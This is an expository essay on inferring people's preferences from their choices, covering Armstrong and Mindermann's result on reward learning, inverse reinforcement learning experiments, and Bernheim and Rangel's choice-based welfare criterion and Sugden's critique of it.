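Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They explain behaviour by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's skill, ignorance and bias. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

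p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's policy π completely, so the observer would learn nothing from watching for longer. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is very short because it only needs the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

Suppose a cafeteria counter offers pie and soup. A customer in a hurry takes whichever comes first, but when he has time to look at both, he takes the soup. Each row of this table is a complete explanation of his choices.

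| Planner | Reward | What the director should do for him |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 for doing exactly what he does, 0 for anything else | Leave him alone, since he always gets what he wants |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 for doing exactly what he does, 0 for anything else | Stop him from doing whatever he is about to do |
| Indifferent to reward | 0 for everything | Nothing, since nothing matters to him |
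| Careless when hurried, otherwise sensible | Soup is better than pie | Put the soup first |
| Careless when hurried, otherwise perverse | Pie is better than soup | Put the pie first |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the top three pairs degenerate. Most people would choose the fourth, but the customer's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it.

The mistake could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to an assistant that knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

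### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function pair, K(p, R), by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Adding one instruction to that program, to apply the planner to the reward function, makes it output the policy. So no pair that explains the customer's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

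The degenerate pairs come close to this limit. Given a program for the customer's policy, a programmer needs only a line or two to write "reward 1 if the action is what the policy would do, and 0 otherwise". It follows that

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour, where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. If c is small, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little to the program, so the fifth row of the table is about as simple as the fourth. An observer who looks for simplicity therefore can't tell what the customer wants from its exact opposite.

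Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that a reasonable pair must include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include that difference. Another reason is that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, so a description that matches one person's judgement contains information about that person as well as about the customer.

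The simplicity result depends on a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which c is small. Somebody could design a language in which the fourth row is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann would consider that cheating, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Including a program's running time in the measure of complexity does not remove the difficulty.

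The more important assumption is that any planner is possible. If an observer has grounds to rule out perverse and indifferent planners, the theorem does not apply. The theorem shows that an observer needs a premise from outside people's behaviour, about either how they choose or what they want. People may still have preferences that others can discover.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what is the case implies what ought to be. They add that people often agree about what others want, so people must already share some of these assumptions. But the label covers both psychological claims that other evidence could refute, such as that hurried customers don't look past the first dish, and judgements about which of a person's conflicting choices should count.

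### Assuming rationality is not enough

An economist might hope to avoid the problem by assuming that people never make mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show why this fails. Somebody who always chooses cake over a painful death could still, as far as her choices show, be happiest if death were her only option. Her utility u would depend on what else was available as well as on what she got:

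u(death, when only death is available) > u(cake, when both are available) > u(death, when both are available).

She never reveals the left-hand side, because cake is available whenever she has a choice. Letting her choose between having one option and having two doesn't help, since cake is then available too.

Kőszegi and Rabin give the realistic example of a person who always shares when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may share only to avoid guilt, in which case she would be happier without the opportunity. Economists usually assume that unchosen options do not affect well-being, and no choice can test that assumption.

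In data from many people, choices can also look inconsistent because people with different tastes faced different menus. Suppose the share of customers who take soup rises when the cafeteria adds a salad. This could be a decoy effect, but every customer may have chosen consistently if more soup lovers happened to visit the counter with the salad. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) proves that any set of choice data is consistent with rational choice if the options people face can depend on their tastes. An experimenter can rule out this dependence by assigning menus at random, but an observer who has only sales figures usually can't.

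### Assuming that people choose well on some occasions

The Boltzmann choice rule gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming that people choose better options more often, which excludes both the perverse customer and the indifferent one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists and computer scientists independently developed nearly the same mathematics for sequences of choices. Both assume that people maximise expected reward, and both attribute the apparent randomness in choices to influences the observer can't see.

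That assumption can be good enough to be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a model of drivers' preferences that a team at Google fitted to 110 million trips. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Route choice is a favourable case because drivers make the same kind of decision often and generally want to reach their destination.

Even for a chooser who follows the rule exactly, the reward function is not unique. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, an observer can add any function Φ of the current state s, provided he subtracts its discounted expected value in the next state s′:

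r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)].

Here a is the action and β the discount factor. Replacing r with r′ is like paying a walker £1 whenever she is on a certain street and charging her the discounted value of that payment one step earlier. Her best route stays the same. This ambiguity is far less serious than a reversed reward, because in the same surroundings the same behaviour is best under both r and r′.

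The effect of using a wrong model of how a person chooses depends on how the model is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the observer assumes α = 1 in the Boltzmann rule when the true value is 2, he infers rewards that are twice as large but in the same order. If no reward function within his model reproduces the person's behaviour, his estimate can stay wrong however many demonstrations he sees.

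Researchers also need assumptions about the noise in their measures. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares two noisy measures of one preference: whether people choose an option over a sum of money, and what value they state for it. If the noise is identical in both, the two measures must imply the same probability of preferring the option. If the noise may differ, the measures can disagree in many ways even when a person's preference is stable. Economists who find a gap therefore need to know something about the noise before they can conclude that the person's preferences changed.

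Kőszegi and Rabin's method of using bets to find mistaken beliefs can also reveal preferences (*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, 2008). In their example, someone has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. She asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the opposite. Taken alone, these choices look like a strange taste for matching fruit to coin flips.

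But she also bets money on tails after a run of heads, even when betting on heads would give her a better chance of winning. If she wants to win, she must think tails is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Once the observer identifies this error, they can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she puts them on the side she thinks is more likely.

This inference relies on two factual assumptions, that she wants money and that she does not enjoy betting on tails for its own sake. Few people would dispute either, but any assumption about when people value a mug correctly is less obvious.

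### Learning the bias from known goals

If researchers know what someone wants in some tasks, they can study how she falls short and apply what they learn to tasks where her goal is unknown. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers chose perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid it, looked only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or too cautious about slipping off their path. Adding a randomly erring version of each made 12 kinds of walker.

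The researchers gave a neural network 8,000 examples of a walker's behaviour. In one method, the network learned the walker's planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on the other 1,000. In another, without any known rewards, it first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted both the planner and its estimates of the rewards to fit the walker's behaviour. Each method's score was the amount of true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards.

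| How the network treated the walker | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The bottom row is a practical example of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Without a starting assumption that the walker was competent, the network learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what the walker would do. For walkers who chose perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves on new grids, compared with 62–64% for the two methods that inferred the rewards well. A company that chose a model by predictive accuracy alone would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

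Learning the bias also lowered some scores. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation that assumed nearly perfect choice, the score for perfect walkers rose from under 90% to 98%. The calculation also scored at least 96% for four of the five kinds of biased walker without random errors, although its assumption was wrong for all of them. The researchers suggest that a walker who eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, whatever route he took. But the calculation scored only about 9% for some walkers who made random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that researchers will need to combine learning with some knowledge of human biases.

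The method also relies on people planning the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. In the mug experiment, students readily traded tokens with a known cash value but were reluctant to trade mugs. A model of their planning learned from the token trades would include little effect of ownership, so researchers who used it would misinterpret the students' behaviour with mugs. Researchers can't directly test whether a bias carries over from one task to another when the goal in the second task is what they are trying to find out.

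### Decisions under uncertainty

Some decisions reveal more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If every diagnosis were certain, all competent doctors would make the same decisions, and nobody could tell how each doctor weighs missing a heart attack against treating a patient unnecessarily.

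Now suppose a patient has a probability q of having a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone unnecessarily and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat a heart attack. The expected cost of treating is c(1 − q), and the expected cost of not treating is (1 − c)q. Treating is the better choice when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c.

The doctor's threshold therefore reveals her values. If she treats everyone whose risk is at least 10%, then c = 0.1, and she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

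Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions an observer needs. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to see

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If no patient is near the threshold, no number of decisions is enough.

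The method still works with some kinds of error. For example, a rushed doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can work out the risk from those two measurements and find her threshold as before. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer who doesn't know which measurements she uses can still recover c under further technical conditions, though he needs to see many more decisions.

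However, the observer must know the true probabilities and assume that the doctor minimises expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell leave other ways of responding to risk, such as prospect theory, to future work. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains gives a 10% chance a weight of about 19%. If the doctor weighted risks this way, her 10% threshold would mean that c is 0.19 and that she considers a missed heart attack only about four times as bad, rather than nine. Her decisions to treat would not be enough to tell which ratio is right, but the observer could ask her to estimate patients' risks.

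### Testing people and asking them

An observer who can intervene has more evidence than one who only sees choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. Suppose she remembers every good restaurant meal as good, but also remembers half of the bad ones as good. A restaurant that is good 40% of the time will seem good 70% of the time, and one that is good 80% of the time will seem good 90% of the time. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person in a town where the true rates are 70% and 90%.

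Statistical programs given only the choices correctly classified users as biased or unbiased half the time, no better than chance. An observer who also saw the outcomes could distinguish the two groups. The restaurant's real success rate serves the same purpose here as the weather records did in the insurance example.

Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, in which a user who is confident in an option tends to overlook its failures. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two types almost completely. The test cannot identify a user who notices all failures but misses some successes. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

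Another approach is to ask people whether they think they have made a mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to report which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries, and those whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom. This is better evidence of error than inconsistency alone, because the participants endorsed the standard themselves. An observer also learns which of the conflicting choices they give up.

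Reflection does not always produce a stable answer, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about which answers to the Allais gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. What people say is also behaviour, so to use it as evidence, the observer must assume that they usually understand the question, know what they want and tell the truth. He can check whether they understand the question with a comprehension test, such as asking a household to work out its annual bill under two electricity tariffs.

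Looking at how a person reaches a decision could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it stays in when its estimated chance of winning is above one half or below. But the observer would have to know that the number labelled "chance of winning" represents that, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain.

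### Facts and judgements of value

Even a clear mistake may not show what someone wants. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic, and predicts that she will, but asks for one during labour. She may have been wrong because she underestimated the pain, in which case the anaesthetic is better for her. Or she may have had a self-control problem, in which case she would have been better off keeping to her plan.

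Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that would distinguish the two theories. A midwife could also ask whether the pain was worse than the woman had expected. If it was, her plan rested on a factual error. But if the pain was exactly as bad as she had expected and she was wrong only about what she would do, calling this a self-control problem gives the plan she made while calm priority over her request during labour, which is a value judgement.

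Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe the same disagreement in general terms. Some people trust choices made in advance because temptation is absent, while others trust choices made in the moment because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

More detailed psychology does not remove the need for such judgements. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models choices as the joint product of two mental systems, one of them deliberate. If the model is right, an observer can recover the deliberate system's ranking from choices between two options combined with choices among three, but not from choices between two alone. The observer must still decide whether that ranking is the one to serve.

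The same is true of the woman with the mug. If she expects to miss it for months but would forget it by the weekend, her price of $7.12 rests on a false prediction, and an experimenter could find that out by taking the mug away and asking her later. If she would miss it as much as she expects, she has made no factual error that would justify lowering her price. Her friend would then have to judge whether losing a mug should count for more than gaining one, and no further measurement of the woman's behaviour will answer that.

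## Judging welfare only where choices agree

If the friend must first know what a mug is really worth to the woman, he can't decide whether to give her the mug or $5. Bernheim and Rangel propose that he stop trying to find out. Economists usually respect choices as evidence of what people want, but Bernheim and Rangel respect them simply because they are choices, so they don't need a ranking behind them. They rank one option above another for her if she always chooses it over the other, and leave the two unranked if her choices conflict.

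Bernheim, writing alone in 2016, adds a psychological reason for doing without latent preferences. At a given moment he may be worried about money, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, yet have no overall sense of his well-being. He thinks that people combine these feelings only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weight they give to each can depend on the setting. If he is right, conflicting choices made in different settings may both be sound.

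### Which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel call a set of options A together with a frame f a generalised choice situation, written (A, f). C(A, f) now stands for the options the person is willing to choose in that situation, and there may be more than one. The welfare-relevant domain is the set of situations that an observer uses to judge welfare. The observer can include every situation, or leave some out and say why.

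The planner also has to decide what belongs to an option and what belongs to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else made the decision for the chooser. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The hour at which the chooser would have decided no longer applies when the planner decides for her, so it is part of the frame. By this test, her hunger when she eats is part of the option, while her hunger when she orders is part of the frame.

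The unambiguous choice relation, P*, ranks x above y if she never chooses y when x is available. In symbols,

x P* y ⇔ y ∉ C(A, f) for every (A, f) in the domain where A contains both x and y.

Suppose a cafeteria customer takes an apple when the apples are in front of the cake, and cake when the cake is in front of the apples. He never takes a bun when either is available. If both displays are in the domain, P* ranks the apple and the cake above the bun, but does not rank them against each other. The director learns that replacing either of them with buns would be worse for this customer, but not which to put in front.

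Now suppose she discovers that the cake stand is tall enough to hide the apples behind it from customers. She has a reason to drop the choices made with the cake in front. In the remaining choices, he never takes cake when there is an apple, so P* ranks the apple above the cake. Dropping situations can add rankings to P* but never remove any, because a pair that passes the test in a domain also passes it in any part of that domain.

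### Why P* never runs in a circle

A criterion that ranked soup above pie, pie above salad and salad above soup would be useless, because the director could always replace a customer's dish with a higher-ranked one. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* cannot rank dishes in a circle like this. Suppose it did, and all three dishes were on the counter. The customer couldn't choose pie with soup there, salad with pie there, or soup with salad there. But he must choose something, so the circle is impossible. The same argument works for any number of dishes.

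The proof requires the domain to include at least one situation with exactly those three dishes. Suppose the customer chooses soup over pie, pie over salad and salad over soup when he sees them in pairs, and chooses soup when he sees all three. P* ranks soup above pie and pie above salad, but leaves soup and salad unranked because he has chosen each when the other was available. If an observer trusted only choices between two dishes, perhaps because they are simpler, the choice from all three would be excluded and P* would rank the dishes in a circle again.

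P* also never overrules a choice in the domain. If the customer takes cake in some situation that counts, P* will not rank anything else on that counter above cake. Other criteria share this property, including one that never ranks anything, but none of them ranks a pair that P* leaves unranked. Suppose a rival criterion ranks the apple above the cake when P* does not. Then in some situation in the domain, the customer took cake with an apple available. The rival implies that he chose badly there, which overrules his choice. Bernheim and Rangel therefore call P* the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice.

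Bernheim later showed that P* is the only relation with three properties. It has no cycles, it ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it never implies that a choice in the domain was a mistake. The third property is reasonable only if the observer has already removed the choices he can identify as mistakes, so the welfare judgments depend heavily on how he does that.

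### Bounds on the value of a mug

P* can also put limits on what something is worth. The woman in the mug example wants at least $7.12 for a mug she owns but would give up no more than $3.12 in cash to get one. If both frames count, the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her. An observer can then judge offers outside that range without knowing whether she overweights losses or underweights gains.

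| Price of the mug | Gain at her value as a chooser | Gain at her value as an owner | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.12 | $5.12 | Gain |
| $5 | −$1.88 | $2.12 | Undetermined |
| $8 | −$4.88 | −$0.88 | Loss |

In general, let v(f) be the amount of money that a change is worth to a person in frame f. If the change costs her p, her gain lies between

min v(f) − p and max v(f) − p,

where the minimum and maximum run over all the frames in the domain. If a policy costs less than the lower value it is an improvement, and if it costs more than the upper value it does harm. Between the two, Bernheim would have the economist report that the effect is ambiguous. Adding frames can only widen the range, and dropping them can only narrow it.

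The friend with a mug and $5 to give therefore gets no answer unless he can show that the woman misunderstood something in one of the two frames.

### Misunderstanding as the test

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim wants to avoid this circular reasoning. He imagines Norma, who must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has seen inside both, but she now thinks the yellow box contains bananas. She likes bananas better than apples, so she takes the yellow box.

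Norma is entitled to her own judgement about fruit, but her judgement about the boxes depends on a false belief about their contents. Bernheim calls this characterisation failure, which means that she has misread her options or their consequences, given the information available to her. He counts her choice as a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking inside both again, since she might prefer pears to apples anyway. In that case, the observer disregards her original choice. The observer needs to know only that she had forgotten the pears and would have chosen differently if she had remembered them, not that she was expecting bananas.

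He can ask her beforehand what she thinks is in the boxes. What she says afterwards may also help, if it is specific enough. "I wish I had picked the red box" might just mean that she has changed her mind, whereas "I thought there were bananas in this one" identifies her mistake. Evidence about attention and perception can also help identify mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel describe a man who chooses one option when he hears both described, but the other when he has to read part of the description. If he had to read that part in a dark room, they would follow the choice he made after hearing everything.

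For Bernheim, a conflict between two choices does not show that either is wrong. He discusses a study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, who found that shoppers bought less when shelf prices included sales tax. They treated purchases made without the tax on the label as mistaken, although their own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim points out that the new labels might have made people dwell on giving money to the government, which would change their choices without correcting any error.

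By this standard, both mug valuations stay in the domain unless someone can show that owners or choosers are wrong about what having a mug will be like. The snack orders are easier to challenge, because Bernheim and Rangel count a wrong forecast of consequences as a misunderstanding. An observer could therefore drop an order from a hungry worker who wrongly expected to be just as hungry when the snack arrived.

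When a worker orders fruit for next week and then takes a Mars bar on the day, it is harder to justify disregarding either choice, because he may fully understand both options each time. Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking him in advance which choice should count cannot show that advance choices are the better guide, because his answer would also be a choice made in advance.

The test can still support a nudge. In another of Bernheim's examples, a man who knows little about finance saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would get him to save 10% of his income without teaching him anything. After a session with an adviser who explains the consequences but makes no recommendation, he would save 8%, or 10% if his only other option were to save nothing. If the man demonstrably understood the adviser but not the advertisements, Bernheim would count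 only the choices made after the session. Judged by those choices, the man is better off with the advertisements than without them, though they persuade him to save slightly too much.

### An experiment with compound interest

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used the same idea to test financial education. They recruited American adults through an online labour market, 504 in 2014 and 401 in 2018. Each participant watched a video, then valued ten payments of $12 to $20 that would arrive in 36 or 72 days. Participants valued each payment twice, once described plainly and once as the proceeds of an investment, and the researchers did not tell them that the two descriptions were equivalent. For example, a payment might be described as $20 in 72 days, or as what $10 would grow to in 72 days at 1% a day with daily compounding, which is also about $20.

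For each description, participants chose between the future payment and various sums paid within two days. Each participant had a 75% chance of being paid according to one of these decisions, picked at random. Finally, participants answered five questions about compound interest.

The researchers used the gap between the two valuations to measure the harm done by misunderstanding. Suppose someone values the plain payment at $14 and the investment at $10. If the investment costs $12, she turns it down and misses a gain of $2, judged by her valuation of the plain payment. If it costs just over $10, she misses a gain of almost $4. The misunderstanding can therefore cost her at most $4, which is the gap between her valuations.

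The main video in 2014 explained compound interest using text from a popular investment guide. The 2018 version added practice questions with automatic feedback. Control groups learned about a different investment topic, with practice questions in 2018 but not in 2014. The table gives valuations in cents per dollar of the future payment.

| | 2014 control | 2014 video | 2018 control | 2018 video and practice |
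|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on compound interest | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Average value of the payment described as an investment | 59 | 73 | 60 | 75 |
| Average gap between the two valuations | 24.4 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 18.6 |

The two lessons did equally well on the measures in the first two rows. Both taught people about compound interest and led them to put a higher value on investments, which most of them had undervalued. But only the lesson with practice reliably reduced the gap, by about 28%. The 2014 video had raised valuations generally, even among people who already valued the investments correctly or too highly.

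Two other groups in 2014 each saw only part of the video. One group's version taught a rule for working out how fast money doubles. It raised test scores to 65% but had no clear effect on valuations. The other group's version kept a simple explanation of compound interest and the inspirational material, such as stories of small savings that grew into fortunes. It raised test scores only to 49%, but raised the average valuation of the investments to 78 cents.

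The inspirational video also reduced the gap, to 19.8 cents. Enthusiasm can bring two valuations closer together, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that people understand interest much better. The 2018 lesson also raised the value of the plain payments by seven or eight cents. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a large improvement.

### Which description is the right one?

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden accepts that correcting a choice like Norma's may be reasonable, but he rejects plain valuations as the standard. An investment's final value and its rate of return are two ways of summarising the same cash flow, and investment firms use both. He compares them to two languages, with compound interest as the rules for translating between them. Someone who values an investment differently under the two descriptions and fails a test on compound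 interest can't translate, but this doesn't show that she was right in one language and wrong in the other.

In his 2021 reply to Sugden, Bernheim defended the experiment by arguing that it assumes only that people care about the sizes of the immediate and delayed payments. Sugden answered that if this means they care about the cash flow, it would be just as true that they care about the rate of return.

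However, the two descriptions are not quite equal in this experiment. The researchers invest the $10, and the participant gives up some other amount. If she gives up $14 to receive $20 in 72 days, her own money earns about 0.5% a day, not the 1% in the description. She has to work out the final payment before she can find out what she will earn. Sugden's objection is stronger for an ordinary savings account, where the advertised rate is the rate on the saver's own money.

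Bernheim also suggests using people's choices to find out which description they consider incomplete. People who see only the rate might pay to learn the final payment, while people who see the final payment might pay nothing to learn the starting sum and the rate. Those choices would show that the plain description gives people the information they want.

Bernheim's method treats Norma's answer as having two parts, a factual belief about how much she will receive and a personal judgement about how much she minds waiting. Sugden's deeper objection is that people without financial training probably don't think this way. If Norma reacts to the description as a whole, there may be no separate belief for the observer to correct. He thinks it is elitist to call her everyday decisions mistaken because she hasn't learned the mathematics of rational choice theory.

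The plain valuations partly support this doubt. Participants in the control groups valued a dollar in 72 days at about 70 cents. Refusing to pay more means turning down a return of over 500% a year, and some participants might have answered differently if the researchers had told them so. Ambuehl and colleagues acknowledge that other biases are probably present, such as impatience or doubt that the money would arrive. They show that, under certain assumptions, these biases multiply every gap by roughly the same factor. The comparison between the two lessons then still holds, but the true loss may not be 25 cents per dollar.

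If the observer can't decide which description to trust, he can keep both valuations. The person who gave $14 and $10 would then count as better off with the investment at any price below $10 and worse off at any price above $14. The dispute with Sugden is about whether the observer may narrow that range to $14.

### How much guidance is left

In *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden called the advice to accept such ambiguity "rather unhelpful", but he now says this was unfair. How helpful the advice is depends on how much a person's choices conflict and on which question the observer needs to answer.

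Bernheim gives a favourable example from a 2015 study of American pension plans that he carried out with Fradkin and Popov. Workers tend to stay at whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default, as if changing it were a great deal of trouble. In other frames, such as committing themselves a day in advance, they might act as if changing it were very little trouble. The researchers found that the best default depends surprisingly little on which frame is used to judge workers' welfare.

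The reason is that only workers who opt out bear the cost of doing so, and it seems low to most of them. Suppose four workers out of ten opt out and act as if this cost them $50 each, while the six who stay act as if it would cost them $2,000 each. The average apparent cost is $1,220. But the costs that workers actually incur total 4 × $50 = $200, or nothing if an economist decides that they are illusory. The welfare estimates from the two frames therefore differ by only $20 a worker.

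Other questions will not have such a convenient structure. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* comes close to the ordinary revealed preference ranking when a person's choices in every frame are close to those of a consistent chooser. They also warn that if the domain included every conceivable situation, choices might conflict so often that they would be "essentially useless as a normative guide". One conflicting choice is enough to remove a ranking. If the cafeteria customer once takes a bun with an apple in front of him, P* no longer ranks the apple above the bun unless the observer has grounds to drop that choice.

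He could ignore rare exceptions, but Bernheim and Rangel see two difficulties. There are many ways to count how often something happens, and the rare situation may be the one in which the person understood her options best.

Ambiguity also makes some reassuring results easier to get. Bernheim and Rangel assume almost nothing about how consumers behave, yet prove that if every choice counts and firms maximise profits, no feasible change to the outcome of a competitive market would give every consumer something ranked above what they have under P*. But the more a consumer's choices conflict, the fewer changes count as improvements for her under P*, so an outcome can pass this test partly because P* leaves many alternatives unranked.

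Manzini and Mariotti argue that a policymaker who sees inconsistent choices should instead use a model of how people choose. A model can rank more of the options. From a customer's two conflicting rankings of soup, salad and pie, Rubinstein and Salant's method recovered a complete ranking, with salad in the middle. P* would rank soup above pie but leave salad unranked. However, an observer who doubts Rubinstein and Salant's assumptions about the customer's errors has no grounds for ranking salad.

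## Whether there is a consistent preference to recover

Rubinstein and Salant's method can recover where a customer ranks salad only if the customer has a ranking that includes it. Infante and colleagues see no good reason to assume that people have consistent latent preferences. Where people have no such preferences, better data and models will not reveal them.

### From "as judged by themselves" to an inner reasoner

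Latent preferences can guide the cafeteria director only if they stay the same when the dishes move. Infante and colleagues add that these preferences must be the customer's own judgements, since Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off as judged by themselves.

If economists were aiming at some objective good, such as health, they could measure it directly. They would have no reason to ask what a customer would choose if he made no errors.

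Consistency would be easy to explain if there were an objective standard. A ranking of electricity tariffs by cost can't be circular, because the annual bills are numbers, but nothing guarantees that a person's own judgements about cake and apples are consistent. If they are, the way he forms them must make them so. He must be capable of reasoning that would lead him, if he made no errors, to a definite ranking that doesn't depend on where the dishes are placed.

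Infante and colleagues object that nobody has described this reasoning. Economists list the faults it is free of, such as inattention and weak will, but don't explain how it turns a customer's tastes into a ranking. Rational choice theory doesn't explain this either, because it covers whether preferences are consistent with each other, not how people arrive at them. A teacher can mark a sum wrong because the rules of addition lead to a right answer, but an economist who calls the choice of cake wrong has no comparable rules for working out the right choice.

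The critics call the missing reasoner the inner rational agent. In their view, economists who purify preferences treat each person as a perfectly consistent chooser inside a psychological shell, which supplies poor information and carries out decisions badly. The critics use this metaphor to describe the assumption that everyone has the capacity to reach consistent judgements by error-free reasoning.

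### What attention explains

In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) tried to find a mental process that could play this part. He considers the workers who ordered a snack for the following week. Hungry workers pay more attention to the energy and taste of a Mars bar, while workers who have just eaten pay more attention to how refreshing and healthy an apple is. The same mechanism explains both orders, and calling one way of dividing attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation.

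If an economist took equal attention to every attribute as the neutral case, the result would depend on how he counted attributes. Suppose a worker rates the Mars bar four points better for taste and the apple three points better for its effect on his body. With equal attention, the Mars bar scores higher, 4 to 3. But if the economist splits the effect on the body into health and slimness, and the apple is three points better on each, the apple scores higher, 6 to 4.

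Sugden's point about explanation does not by itself show that there is no consistent preference to recover. A psychologist can explain why a child got a sum wrong without mentioning the right answer, but the sum still has one. The objection works for snacks because a choice between snacks, unlike a sum, has no independent right answer.

Some economists might look for the inner agent in what psychologists call System 2, the slow, reflective part of the mind, as opposed to the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues doubt that System 2 can serve as that agent. System 1 evolved first, so it should be able to produce reasonably successful actions by itself, and System 2 seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty. Psychologists therefore have no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce a complete set of preferences without System 1.

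### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues also imagine removing a person's errors. Joe, an ordinary man, takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is more prominent on the counter, and would pay slightly extra to have it. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, along with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory containing every published fact. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's latent preferences. If SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it stood, the director should put the fruit in front for Joe.

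The position of the cake might still sway Joe. The game theorist Michael Bacharach argued that people's choices depend on how they describe their options to themselves. Joe may see his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". If so, he sees two different options after the director swaps the dishes. He contradicts himself only if the cake at the front and the cake at the back are the same option, and decision theory doesn't settle which options count as the same.

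Many people would answer that a dish's place on the counter is no reason to value it more, so Infante and colleagues also consider a SuperReasoner who accepts this. He may still be unable to conclude that either dish is better. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but even with his intelligence and information, he has no rule for weighing health against enjoyment.

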